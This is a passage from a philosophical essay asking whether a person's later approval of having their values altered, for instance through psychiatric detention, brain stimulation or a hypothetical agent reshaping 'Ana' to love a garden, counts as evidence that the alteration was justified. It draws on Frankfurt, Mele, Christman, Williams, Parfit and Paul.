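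The gap between countries is hard to interpret, because some hospitals may treat people better, detain only those who are more obviously ill, or lose touch with more of their angriest patients. But all of these figures include a substantial number of patients who don't endorse what the doctors did. Although this is uncomfortable for psychiatrists, it gives some support to using patients' opinions as evidence, because it shows that the treatment doesn't make everyone approve of it.

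We also can't tell how well the patients' later approval supports the decisions to detain them, because Gardner and colleagues had no way of identifying mistaken detentions. They acknowledge that some of the patients who said they didn't need hospital may have been right. If about half of wrongly detained patients also come to approve, the 52% figure can't show whether the doctors chose well.

In a passage that Gardner and colleagues quote, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer considers the possibility that many patients later approve of what was done to them. He says this approval doesn't cancel the earlier refusal, but may show that we were right not to give the refusal too much weight. Later approval is therefore more useful as evidence about a policy than about an individual case. Chwang allows that we might judge a detention by what the psychiatrist could reasonably expect. Even by that standard,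 odds like those in Pennsylvania and Virginia don't justify expecting a refusing patient to consent later.

### A man with two settings

Sects and hospitals take weeks to change people, so differences between what people think before and after also reflect whatever else happened in those weeks. Deep brain stimulation can work much faster. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and connect them to a stimulator in the chest, usually to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. The current can also affect mood and judgement, and most of these effects fade within hours of switching it off.

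Leentjens and colleagues (2004), in *Manipulation of mental competence*, describe a 62-year-old Dutchman who had been using a brain stimulator for three years. The stimulation relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his insight and judgement returned, but his movement became so bad that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that controlled both conditions. He could live in a nursing home, bedridden and of sound mind, or on a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move about and look after himself. Mania is an uncommon complication, and Beeker, Schlaepfer and Coenen (2017), in *Autonomy in Depressive Patients Undergoing DBS-Treatment*, put its rate at about 4% for stimulation of the same part of the brain.

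The doctors judged him competent to choose only when the stimulator was off. In that state he chose to have it on, and they had him legally committed to the ward, as he wished. The published summary mentions no contrary choice while he was stimulated, though people sometimes imagine the case as a disagreement between two selves, one for each setting.

This is almost the reverse of what happened to Ana. When he was unaltered, the Dutchman knew what the alteration was like because he had lived with it, and he asked for it. His doctors didn't need his later approval. If he was delighted with life on the ward, that added nothing to their authority, since they had already judged that he wasn't competent in that condition.

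It is less clear that the unstimulated state was a fair one in which to decide. He could reason about his future, but he was bedridden and strongly wished not to be. A competence test assesses whether someone can understand the relevant information, weigh it and communicate a decision. He could pass it and still be under great pressure from the symptoms that stimulation would relieve.

Philosophers have disagreed about what he was choosing. In *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013), Felicitas Kraemer suggests that he may have felt more like himself when stimulated, and so had to choose between authenticity and autonomy. Walter Glannon saw a paradox about autonomy alone, in which an autonomous decision removes the ability to make any more. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that Kraemer's reading is speculative, because nobody has published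 the patient's own account of how either state felt. The choice may also have been less dramatic than either reading implies. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, describe a margin between poor movement and poor judgement that narrowed as the disease progressed, until only the two extremes remained.

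The doctors could follow the man's wishes in one state because he was not competent to decide in the other. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, consider what to do when a patient is competent in both states but wants different things in each. They invent a patient, Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low, and she prefers a simple operation that will leave the cancer in place. With it off, she feels more confident and prefers a harder operation that might remove the cancer. She understands the options equally well in both states.

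Doctors might follow the preference Ruth has in her usual setting, since that is probably where she will live with the result. But the setting may have to change as her illness develops. They might follow her latest competent decision, as English law already does, but she may have made it after only an afternoon in a setting. Following her earliest decision would be no less arbitrary and would give her the least time to think. A more promising method is to record her reasons word for word in each setting and show them to her in the other.

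Ruth may still disagree with herself after reading both sets of reasons. Meier and D'Sa point out that she has no neutral viewpoint from which to judge between them, because the stimulator is always either on or off. Patients also often can't tell which of their thoughts the current has influenced. A relative who knows her well might notice, but he would bring his own opinions. Finally, Meier and D'Sa suggest looking for a treatment that she would choose both with the stimulator on and with it off, which is the best outcome when such a treatment exists. They don't say which method is best overall. They think it is more urgent that doctors offer to ask twice, because most currently don't.

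Some of these rules would serve Ana badly. After a few years in the garden, her altered state is her usual one and her latest decision is always to stay, so an agent could satisfy either rule just by waiting. Following her earliest decision would favour her old self, but she could then never change her mind. For Ana, a treatment acceptable in both states would be a life that both selves rate highly, perhaps a garden with an open gate. Ruth's doctors can at least switch her back and ask her again before they operate, a chance Ana's agent never gave her.

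Brain stimulation doesn't always make people approve of it, even when it works. Richter quotes patients with Parkinson's disease who said they felt like a robot or an electric doll.

### Those who have lived both ways

Ruth, Ana and the Dutchman have each experienced two conditions, so they may seem to be the right people to compare the two. John Stuart Mill used this idea in *Utilitarianism* (1861) as a test of which of two pleasures is more valuable. He proposed asking people who have experienced both. If all or almost all of them decidedly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, it is the better pleasure. Mill used the test to argue that the pleasures of the mind are superior to those of the body. A pig may be satisfied with its life, but it can't compare the two kinds of pleasure because it has only experienced those of the body.

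Mill's test requires judges who have tried both ways of life and are equally capable of appreciating and enjoying both. Only Ana's later self has lived in both places, but she has lost her taste for the open life, so she doesn't qualify. If the rescuer restores her old values, she will lose her taste for the garden and won't qualify then either.

Mill knew that people sometimes give up higher pleasures for lower ones. He thought hardship or neglect could easily destroy the capacity for noble feelings, and he doubted that anyone who remained equally open to both kinds of pleasure had ever knowingly chosen the lower. On this view, a scholar who takes to drink is not a counterexample to his test, but the test becomes harder to use. We have to decide whether someone can still appreciate what he has given up, and the main sign that he can't is that he no longer wants it. A critic can therefore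 disqualify anyone whose preference the critic dislikes.

Colostomies raise a more ordinary version of the problem. In a colostomy, a surgeon brings the bowel out through an opening in the abdomen, so that waste collects in a bag. Some are permanent, and surgeons later reverse others. People who have never had one often think it would be worse than patients say it is. If they think so only because they don't know what it is like, people who have had a colostomy and then recovered normal function should agree with current patients, because they have recently lived both ways.

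Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Misremembering colostomies?* They surveyed 195 patients by post, 100 of whom had had their colostomies reversed, and recruited 567 members of the public online. Each group valued life with a colostomy using the time trade-off method, which measures how much of their remaining life people would give up to be healthy. If someone thinks eight years in full health would be as good as ten years with a colostomy, life with a colostomy gets a value of 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8, where 1 is full health.

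The former patients gave much lower values than the current patients. Both groups had lived with and without a colostomy, so both were competent to judge on a simple version of Mill's test, yet they disagreed. Their answers varied with the condition they were in when the researchers asked, much as Ana's ratings vary with her most recent modification. But no one had tried to secure the patients' approval.

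The title of the study suggests that former patients misremember. They may recall the shock of the first weeks better than the ordinary months that followed. They also have a reason to think the bag was worth getting rid of, because they went through another operation to remove it. Current patients have as much reason to play down what they can't change. The survey compared different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone changed their mind after the reversal.

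The two groups may also have had different experiences to report. Surgeons reverse temporary colostomies, so most of the former patients had lived with a temporary one, while many of the current patients presumably had a permanent one. In *Happily Hopeless*, Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues followed patients of both kinds for six months, starting a week after the operation. They had predicted that patients with no prospect of reversal would adapt more fully and become happier than those who could hope for one, and they found that patients adapted to permanent colostomies but not to temporary ones. The former patients in the earlier survey may therefore have remembered their colostomies quite accurately, and may have been unhappier with them at the time because they were waiting for a reversal.

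This gives the agent a reason to leave the gate out of Ana's garden. If she thought she might one day get out, she might never settle enough to rate the garden 10.

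## Judging a change by how it was made

If Ana's opinion of the garden depends on who altered her last, we could set the opinion aside and look at how she came to hold it. Courts sometimes treat confessions this way. A judge who learns that the police beat a suspect may exclude his confession without deciding whether it was true. We might likewise exclude Ana's approval because an agent installed it, without first settling whether the garden is a good place to live.

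Judging a change by how it was made only makes sense if the history of an attitude affects whether it is really the person's own. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt denied that it does.

### The willing addict

People want to have some of their desires and to be rid of others. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Frankfurt (1971) called a desire to do something, such as take a drug, a first-order desire. A desire about another desire, such as a wish to stop craving the drug, is a second-order desire. Frankfurt thought that the ability to take sides among one's own desires was part of what made someone a person, and he built an account of freedom on it.

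Frankfurt compared three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict does not want to act on his craving but cannot stop himself. The second, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, has no preference about which of his desires he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive the craving if it faded. He would take the drug whatever he thought of it, so in Frankfurt's terms his will is not free. But he has the will he wants, and Frankfurt concluded that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for doing so.

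Ana resembles the willing addict. She wants to stay in the garden, is glad that she wants to, and would ask the agent to strengthen the desire if she felt it weakening. On Frankfurt's account, she therefore stays freely, because all that matters is how her desires fit together now. It makes no difference whether she came to love the garden over forty years or an agent rewired her last week.

If Ana's love of the garden is her own only because she endorses it, then perhaps she must also endorse that endorsement, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a person can end the series by committing herself decisively to a desire, because such a commitment "resounds" through every higher level and leaves her no further question to settle. Ana has never wavered in her love of the garden, but an agent that can install a desire can presumably also install a decisive commitment to it.

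Frankfurt accepted this consequence. Cyr (2018) quotes a later passage in *Carving a Life from Legacy* where Frankfurt says that a manipulator may give someone an entirely new character, and that she is then responsible for what she does with it. Circumstances beyond our control shape all of us, and he thought it didn't matter whether they were natural forces or another person's plan.

Frankfurt did not excuse the manipulator. In the 1971 paper, he imagines that someone has deliberately turned the willing addict into an addict. Both may be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment may each be fully responsible for a light's going on. So a follower of Frankfurt can hold that Ana stays in the garden freely and that the agent is fully responsible for her staying. Her wish to stay would be truly hers, but it wouldn't follow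 that the agent was allowed to give it to her or that it did her any good.

Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, finds two concerns in Frankfurt's work, which are whether we can fairly judge a person by a desire and whether the desire is part of who she is. If neuroscientists produce a desire by stimulating someone's brain, it is hers in the same broad sense as an itch, because it occurs in her mind. How much weight to give Ana's approval as a verdict on the agent is a third question, because she could own her desires completely and still be a bad judge of whoever gave them to her.

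### Beth's new values

Cyr retells a story that the philosopher Alfred Mele devised to show that history matters. Beth was selfish and rather cruel at school, disliked this about herself, and spent years becoming an exceptionally kind person. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals as a boy but sometimes felt guilty, so he trained himself to do it wholeheartedly. One night, while Beth is asleep, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's, but leaves her memory alone. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but when she thinks it over, she finds that it fits her values perfectly. She decides that morality is a system designed by and for weaklings and that she has finally seen through it, and she kills George without reservation.

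Beth's desires now fit together as well as Chuck's do, so on Frankfurt's account she acts as freely as he would. Many people find this hard to believe. Chuck shaped his own character, but the psychologists took the character Beth had shaped for herself and replaced it overnight. Her case is also close to a self-validating modification, since she thinks her new values are the right ones and would presumably thank the psychologists.

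In *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, Talbert (2009) defends a view like Frankfurt's. He uses an earlier version of the story, in which Beth becomes a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. He thinks that when we blame people, we respond to the ill will they show us. If Beth injures you out of malice, she knows that she is hurting you and doesn't count that as a reason to stop. You can resent this without knowing where she got her values.

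Talbert may be right about blame, but it doesn't follow that we should trust Beth's opinion of the psychologists. When we blame her, we react to what she is like now. Citing her thanks in the psychologists' defence would make her a judge in their case. A judge whom the defendant has picked is unsuitable, whether he is kind or malicious in his own right.

Philosophers also disagree about why Beth seems unfree. Incompatibilists think that nobody is free if earlier causes determine everything we do. According to Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?*, they say that we are noticing Beth's lack of ultimate control. Many compatibilists, who think we can be free even if our actions are determined, say that we are responding to the damage manipulation does to a person's capacities. The appeal to damage is little help when the agent making the change is careful, as in Ana's case, because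 she reasons as well as she ever did and remembers everything.

Mele's own explanation is more detailed. De Marco (2022), in *Manipulation, machine induction, and bypassing*, sets out a condition from Mele's later work. A person is not directly responsible for an act if four things are all true:

- For years, her values ruled out even wanting to do it.
- She was responsible for having those values.
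- A very recent process suddenly and radically changed her values and made the act attractive. It bypassed her control over her own mind, and she neither consented to it nor was responsible for it.
- The change left her either unable to bring herself to do otherwise, or able to do so only because of values that the same process had given her.

Mele included so much because smaller intrusions don't seem to have the same effect. He imagines Carl, who has resolved not to eat snacks for six months. Every day, a manipulator flashes subliminal messages that give Carl a resistible urge to have one, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Carl also gets similar urges on his own, and Mele thinks Carl is responsible for eating the snacks in either case.

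An agent could avoid meeting Mele's condition by changing Ana over ten years, with daily nudges as slight as Carl's urges. That wouldn't show that she was responsible for her new outlook, since Mele offers the condition as one way to lose responsibility, not the only one. But we would need some other way to tell her alteration from a gradual change of heart.

### Would she disown it?

John Christman's theory of autonomy, or self-government, covers slow changes because it depends on what the person would think of the process if she attended to it. He first set it out in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), and Mele's *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993) quotes its three conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she meets all three. First, she didn't resist the desire's development when she attended to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had attended. Second, her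 lack of resistance isn't due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, her reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

On this version, Ana's love of the garden is not autonomous, because she would have resisted, at least at first, if she had watched the agent installing it. But an agent could begin by making her enjoy being altered, and she might then watch the rest with pleasure. The conditions also raise a problem about people nobody has manipulated. A child who fought every piano lesson resisted the process that gave her a love of playing, and it would be strange to say that the love isn't hers. Christman (1993) acknowledged this difficulty in *Defending Historical Autonomy*, writing that he might love being able to play but hate what his crotchety old teacher put him through.

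Christman later changed the test. In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, he asks whether the person would disavow the trait itself if she knew how she had acquired it. By disavowing a trait, he means feeling it as an outside force and wanting to reject it and resist its effects. Suppose a devoted revolutionary discovers that she is devoted only because people once kidnapped and tortured her, a memory she had suppressed. If she would then repudiate her devotion, she was never autonomous in it. The pianist passes this test easily. Someone who thinks his parents were too strict may also pass, and so keep his autonomy, if he still accepts the person he became.

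Unfortunately, Ana seems to pass it too, since she has seen the full account of what the agent did and doesn't disavow anything. Christman had noticed the problem in a similar proposal by Robert Young, objecting in the 1991 paper that conditioning might be strong enough to make someone identify with a desire even after she learned its source. Checking that her values formed a coherent whole wouldn't help either, because a brainwasher could shape an entire life coherently.

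He solves this by setting conditions on the reflection as well. In Christman's later version, the reflection can't result from distorting factors that guarantee a particular answer. His examples are drugs that prevent concentration, torture or intimidation that stops someone considering alternatives, and an education that leaves little chance to raise questions. None of these describes Ana, who is calm and well informed. Only the general rule against guaranteed answers could exclude her.

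We can't read that rule too literally. A loving father is certain to reject selling his daughter, however long he thinks about it, and that certainty is not a distortion. The problem in Ana's case seems to be that the agent would have secured her approval whatever it had done to her, which is also why her gratitude was useless as evidence.

But we can't find out whether Ana has this defect by asking her. If we ask her whether her reflection is sound, she will use the judgement that the agent gave her, and she will say that it is. She would use the same judgement if she reflected again. Someone else has to establish whether her judgement is intact, perhaps from the agent's records or from how other people it altered have turned out. And if they establish that the agent fixed her judgement, they no longer need to know what she would conclude.

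Christman's test is therefore most useful when an alteration is incomplete. The revolutionary's captors gave her a cause but left her able to be appalled by kidnapping, so learning the truth about her past might lead her to reject the cause. Even then, the result may depend on accidents, since Christman admits that irrelevant factors can affect what someone would do in a hypothetical situation. The revolutionary might disown her politics if she learned the truth in a quiet week, but not if she learned it on the day the police arrested her friends.

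### When power produces its own acceptance

The British philosopher Bernard Williams came to a similar problem from politics. He thought a state must secure order, but that a tyranny which does so by terror is no better than the violence it was supposed to end. To be legitimate, a state must also offer each of its subjects a justification they can accept. But a state that controls the schools and newspapers may be able to manufacture their acceptance. Williams therefore proposed that acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified has itself produced that acceptance. Aytac (2021) discusses this idea, which Williams called the critical theory principle, in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*.

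In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams imagined disadvantaged people asking why they believe their society is just. They believe it because their instructors taught them so, and they trust the instructors because the instructors hold their positions under a system they believe is just. They may find no independent way to assess the instructors' authority. Williams thought that someone who learns she accepts a moral claim only because of another person's power has no reason to go on accepting it.

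People who were merely misinformed might give up their opinions once they understood where those opinions came from, but Ana understands and still approves. This doesn't refute Williams, whose claim was about what she has reason to believe, but it means we can't apply his principle just by telling her the truth and seeing what she says.

Aytac reads the principle as an epistemic test of whether people have good grounds for their beliefs. The test identifies circular reasoning, such as trusting a newspaper only because its editorials call it trustworthy. Similarly, Ana trusts the agent because the garden is wonderful, but she thinks the garden is wonderful because of the standards the agent gave her.

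If that is the fault, Williams's phrase "sole reason" matters. Suppose Ana can point to the garden's library, its good doctor and the company of people she admires, and these persuade people the agent has never influenced. Then the agent's power isn't the only support for her opinion. But an agent with reasons that good could have offered them to Ana before altering her, and she could have said no.

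The principle also undermines some of Ana's attitudes more than others. Her belief that the agent treated her rightly is unjustified if the reasons for it are circular, but her enjoyment of the garden doesn't need justification in the same way. A man who learns that he likes aniseed only because his nurse put it in his milk can reasonably go on liking it. So the principle may stop the agent from citing Ana's approval in its own defence without giving her any reason to enjoy the garden less.

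Williams was writing about rulers, and Aytac limits his discussion to state power, where one group coerces another and claims that resisting would be wrong, so it isn't obvious that the principle applies to an agent that only wants to make Ana happy. Its reasoning can still be as circular as a tyrant's. If it altered her without asking and then offers her thanks as proof that it had the right to, it is relying on approval that its own power produced.

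Benevolence might still make some difference. Aytac notes that circular trust is most worrying when we have reason to suspect the source, and that rulers are likely to be biased about their own position. A benevolent agent would give us less reason for suspicion, but to know that it was benevolent, we would need evidence from somewhere other than the people it had altered. Their thanks couldn't reassure us in place of that evidence, and would be unnecessary once we had it.

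If someone asks for a change and can stop it at any time, there may be no coercive power to justify, and the principle doesn't apply. Williams wanted the principle to reveal subtle forms of domination, but Aytac argues that even when it applies, it sometimes picks out people whom nobody has dominated. Suppose a state's harsh treatment of a minority gives the majority a proud identity, and they accept the state's authority because its rulers share that identity. The state's power produced their acceptance without coercing them, so Aytac thinks they are biased but not dominated. An agent's defenders could use the same distinction. If Ana's approval is circular, it can't justify what the agent did, but something else might.

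### Five ways to change a mind

Chwang suggests that brainwashing spoils consent because it bypasses a person's reasoning, which offers a more direct way to inspect the process. On De Marco's definition, a process bypasses someone if it gives her new attitudes or changes existing ones without engaging her capacities for control over her mental life, such as her ability to assess her values and keep or revise them accordingly. If bypassing is what makes an alteration suspect, it should distinguish the ways of changing people that we accept from those we don't.

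Suppose first that the agent persuades Ana by argument. She can examine each argument and reject it if it fails, so nothing bypasses her reasoning. But a patient agent could choose from thousands of sound arguments and present only those that favour the garden, in the order most likely to move her. She might reason well at every step and still reach the conclusion the agent intended. The remedy is to let someone who disagrees with the agent talk to her too, but we would miss the need for it if we checked only whether her reasoning was bypassed.

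A school gives reasons as well, for example when a teacher shows why a proof works. It also relies on praise, marks, repetition and the pupils' wish to be like their friends, and these can change what a child cares about without her weighing anything up. De Marco accepts that many everyday influences may bypass us in this way, so defenders of the idea don't claim that bypassing by itself removes responsibility. A five-year-old is only beginning to be able to assess her values, so a school has less to bypass. A good school develops that ability, and she may later use it to criticise the school.

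A religious upbringing works in much the same way. A small child whose parents teach her to say grace and to share her toys can't assess either lesson, and she absorbs both through habit and affection. If bypassing discredits her later faith, it discredits her generosity too. This is a useful check on critics who would call any religion they disliked brainwashing, but it also means we can't use bypassing to distinguish a gentle religious home from a closed sect. Christman's worry about restrictive education is more helpful, because we can find out whether a growing child may read what her religion's opponents have written and whether she would lose her family if she left the religion.

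A drug that relieves depression bypasses the patient's reasoning more completely than a school does, because it gives her no reasons. Yet most people would think better of it than of many schools. Part of the explanation is that she consents to the drug, and Mele's condition covers only changes made without the person's consent. Another part is that depression can make it hard to weigh reasons, so the drug may restore the capacities it bypassed, without instilling particular views such as support for a political party.

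This defence of the drug depends on a judgement about which states of mind are disorders. Ana's agent could claim that her need for an open life was a chronic anxiety, which the agent had cured. To answer, we would have to explain why wanting freedom is not an illness. Ana's approval doesn't help us explain that. Nor does the fact that the agent bypassed her reasoning, since the doctor's drug also bypassed reasoning.

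If we judge a change by whether it bypassed the person's reasoning, we get the expected answer about Beth, that the psychologists who rewrote her values imposed the new ones on her. But suppose a cruel man, ashamed of himself, asks the same psychologists to give him the values Beth used to have. They bypass his reasoning as thoroughly as they bypassed hers, and he becomes kind. Few people would dismiss his kindness as an imposition. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants it to shape her choices. If so, no list of forbidden techniques will be enough, and we also have to know what the person wanted beforehand.

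Bypassing a person's reasoning is at most a warning sign. A doctor can bypass a patient's reasoning and still help her, and an agent can manage Ana's opinions for years without ever bypassing her reasoning.

Some philosophers judge a change by whether a manipulator caused it. De Marco discusses a case by Xiaofei Liu in which Plum grows up surrounded by random radio signals from a machine that nobody designed or controls. The signals shape his character and reasoning, and he eventually kills someone. Liu thinks Plum is responsible because no one manipulated him. De Marco replies that if the signals had suddenly replaced values Plum had held for years, he would be in Beth's position, and Mele's condition would excuse him even though no one had planned the change.

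The presence of a manipulator seems to affect whether Ana was wronged, but not how much her later approval counts as evidence. If a lightning strike had made her love the garden, she would have nobody to accuse. But her praise would be no better as evidence, because lightning is no more connected to the merits of gardens than an agent that would have made her praise a cellar.

### Everyone had an upbringing

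Chwang recognised that parents also instil the values by which their children later judge them. If we discount Ana's approval because the agent shaped the standards behind it, we may have to discount most people's approval of their parents, and perhaps any other judgement they base on standards they learned at home.

Cyr develops this objection from Greg Egan's story "Reasons to Be Cheerful". Neurological damage leaves a man named Mark unable to enjoy anything for almost two decades. A doctor then gives him a neural prosthesis based on the brains of four thousand dead men. At first he likes nearly everything, so the doctor adds software that lets him adjust his own tastes, and he uses it to fall in love with a customer at the bookshop where he works. When he tells her the whole story, she leaves him because she sees it as a relationship with four thousand dead men. But Mark comes to think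 that he isn't so unusual, because evolution, his parents and chance had already shaped him, and everyone has to make a life out of what they inherit.

Cyr turns Mark's thought into an argument. If I must have controlled the character I act from in order to act freely, then I must have been free when I shaped it. That would require me to have controlled the character I had then, and so on back beyond my birth. Nobody could meet this requirement. So if anyone is ever free, people can act freely from a character they didn't choose, and Beth may do so too. Cyr adds that freedom comes in degrees, as a tennis player's control over her serve does. He thinks Beth has some freedom, but less than an ordinary adult.

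One reply is that the psychologists erased values Beth had spent years forming, whereas parents begin with a child who has no such values. Mele's condition reflects this difference by applying only to people who were already responsible for a long-standing set of values. This explains why we may teach a child to be brave but may not install bravery in a timid adult overnight. But it doesn't protect people whom an agent shapes before they have formed their own values. An agent that designed Bea to love the garden, or that took over the nurseries, would have no such values to erase.

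Another reply is that most upbringings leave people able to question them. Most children eventually meet other families and read books their parents haven't read, and many reject part of what their parents taught them. Most of the first children born into the Unification Church have left it. Since parents often fail to get the approval they hope for, the approval they do get may be some evidence that the upbringing was good. Ana's agent, by contrast, would correct her as soon as she began to doubt. Cyr can accept much of this, since he thinks people gain freedom as they evaluate and reshape their starting point.

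We could also concede part of the objection and say that gratitude to one's parents is weaker evidence than people usually suppose. This is a small concession, because we don't normally judge parents only by their grown children's opinions of them. We also consider whether the children were safe and well taught, and whether they could disagree without fear. The circularity that concerned Williams also affects only some of a person's opinions. If a woman's father taught her both arithmetic and respect for fathers, her opinion of him may be circular, but she can still check her sums against other people's.

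Checks of this kind are possible for most upbringings because parents don't control everyone their children will meet. A woman from a strict home can compare her childhood with a colleague's and see whether she still admires her parents. If Ana's agent altered everybody, all her neighbours would agree that the garden was lovely, so she couldn't check her own judgment by asking them.

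## Whose judgement should count: before, after or idealised

A rescuer who knows exactly how the agent altered Ana still has to decide which judgement of the garden to act on. He could follow her rating from before the alteration, which was 2, or her current rating of 10. He could also combine the two, or try to work out what Ana would want if she were wiser and better informed than she has ever been.

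### The young Russian

The best-known argument for siding with the earlier self comes from *Reasons and Persons*. Parfit imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he asks her to promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

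Someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it, whatever the promise said. Parfit compares this to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and ignore any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The Russian's judgement isn't clouded by drink or illness, so it seems he too can release his wife from her promise. Parfit thinks she can deny this only if she believes he isn't, in the relevant sense, the man she promised. She loves the young socialist and regards her middle-aged husband as that man's later self. On this view, her husband can't release her, just as nobody can release us from a promise to a dead friend to help his children.

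If the agent changed Ana this deeply, we can explain why her thanks don't absolve it. The agent wronged the earlier Ana, who loved the open life, and the later Ana has no authority to forgive it on her behalf.

But dividing a life into selves also limits what the earlier self can demand. In Parfit's view, a promise binds only the self who makes it. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man signed away somebody else's inheritance. Beck adds that the wife has also lived through some twenty years, so she may be a new self who never promised anything. She may even be a widow, since the self she married no longer exists. We could avoid these results by saying that the husband has only partly changed, since he keeps many of his memories and character traits, but then he also keeps some of his authority to release her.

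The same objection applies to Ana. If the woman in the garden is a different self, she can't forgive the agent for what it did to the earlier Ana, but the earlier Ana also can't decide where this later woman should live.

Giving the earlier self a veto would also block moral growth. Suppose the young Russian had despised the peasants and made his wife promise never to let him give them anything. In middle age he gets to know his tenants, is ashamed of himself, and asks her to release him. Hardly anyone would want her to refuse, although the promise has the same form as before. If we hold the socialist to his youthful ideals but not the snob to his, we are judging the ideals, not just deferring to whichever came first. Parfit mentions the pleasure-seeking Italian youth who became St Francis, a change the youth could have prevented if he had had a veto.

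A narrower veto would cover only changes that other people impose. Ana's earlier self could then forbid the agent's alteration without forbidding her own changes of heart. This is more plausible, but it creates a problem for the rescuer. By the time he reaches the garden, the altered Ana who loves it has become the earlier self, because the Ana he hopes to restore would come after her. The same rule that forbade the agent's alteration would therefore let her forbid the rescuer from reversing it.

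Parfit also gives a reason not to ignore later selves. A boy who starts smoking may hardly care that it could kill him in fifty years, because he doesn't identify with the man who will fall ill. Parfit compares future selves to future generations, who have no vote and can't defend themselves against us. The boy's indifference doesn't make the older man's illness less important. Similarly, if someone drags the later Ana out of the garden, her misery still matters even though she once had contempt for the place.

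### The vampires' testimonial

The later self can claim to know what life in the garden is like, which the earlier self could only guess. L. A. Paul examined the importance of such knowledge in *Transformative Experience* (2014). She distinguishes epistemic transformation, which is gaining this new knowledge, from personal transformation, which is a substantial change in someone's core preferences or in how she experiences being herself (definitions quoted in Friedman, *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, 2015). Tasting a new spice gives someone new knowledge but leaves her preferences much as they were.

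In Paul's most famous example, you can become a vampire, but you can't change back. All your friends have already done it. They say they love it and that you can't understand what it is like while you are still human. If you accept, you will probably come to agree with them, but you will then be judging as a vampire.

Paul thinks the usual method of deciding rationally fails for such a choice. In that method, you multiply the value of each option's possible outcomes by their probabilities, add up the results and choose the option with the highest total. Part of an outcome's value is what it would be like for you to live it, which Paul calls its subjective value. You estimate this by imagining yourself in that life. You can't do that if you have never had an experience of that kind, so you can't rank the options.

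Her own solution is to ask whether you want to find out what being a vampire is like, which you can know even if you may not know whether you would enjoy it. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, an overview of the debate, reports that few philosophers have accepted this solution. If an unknown subjective value might be large enough to outweigh everything else, it might also outweigh the value of discovery. And a wish to discover something new doesn't help you choose between two lives that are both new to you.

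The two kinds of transformation have opposite effects on the later self's authority. The vampires deserve a hearing because they have learned what their life is like, but they have also acquired a vampire's preferences, which gives you reason to doubt that they can tell you whether the life would suit the person you are now. Nobody can get the knowledge without the preferences, so nobody can compare the two lives fairly. Mill's test of competent judges failed in Ana's case for the same reason.

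The earlier self may also know enough to decide. Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, imagine Mary, who is wondering whether to have a child. She gives 40% of the weight to what her partner wants, 35% to money and 25% to what parenthood would be like. Her partner wants a child, so having one scores 1 on the first criterion and not having one scores 0. The options are equal on money, so each scores 0.5. She has no idea what parenthood would be like, so on that criterion each option could score anything from 0 to 1. Having a child then scores at least 0.4 + 0.175 = 0.575, and not having one scores at most 0.175 + 0.25 = 0.425, so Mary can choose rationally without knowing what parenthood would be like.

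Ana may be in a similar position. Before the alteration, she couldn't know how the garden would feel to a woman who loved it. But she knew that it had no way out and that she would have to give up whatever she was doing in the world. If those facts mattered enough to her, she had good reason to refuse, however pleasant the garden might be. Reuter and Messerli surveyed people about transformative decisions and found that what the experience would be like often played only a minor role. The vampire case was the only one in which people chose mainly for the sake of discovery.

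People may also be better at imagining new lives than Paul supposes. Villiger cites a meta-analysis which found that people predict their feelings about transformative events no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This is reassuring about becoming a parent, which resembles other experiences in some ways, but less so about becoming a vampire.

Sebo and Paul (2021), in *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience*, stress that transformative experiences change what we care about in ways we can't fully anticipate. Ana's agent, however, could anticipate the change because it had decided what she would care about. It therefore can't treat her enthusiasm as new evidence about the garden.

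### Content either way

Governments influence people's choices in milder ways. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended "nudges", which steer people without removing any options, such as listing the healthy dishes first in a cafeteria. Thaler and Sunstein wanted nudges to make people better off as judged by themselves, so that officials wouldn't impose their own ideas of a good life.

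Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, divides nudges into three groups. Some help people get what they already clearly want, and others help them with a lack of self-control. In the third group, people would be content with the results of two or more nudges, or the nudge shapes the preferences by which they later judge it. Asking whether people are better off by their own judgement works well for the first two groups. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, conclude that this test gives no unique answer for some transformative experiences, because people might be happy whichever way they choose. They suggest that comparing welfare directly might decide such cases, although it is doubtful whether such different lives can be compared.

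When a couple would be happy with or without children, we usually think the choice should be left to them and not made by an official, because no one can claim to be saving them from a mistake. Ana would also have been content in either life, so the agent can't claim that it had to protect her from a mistake, which would have been its best excuse for not asking which life she wanted.

### Adding up the selves

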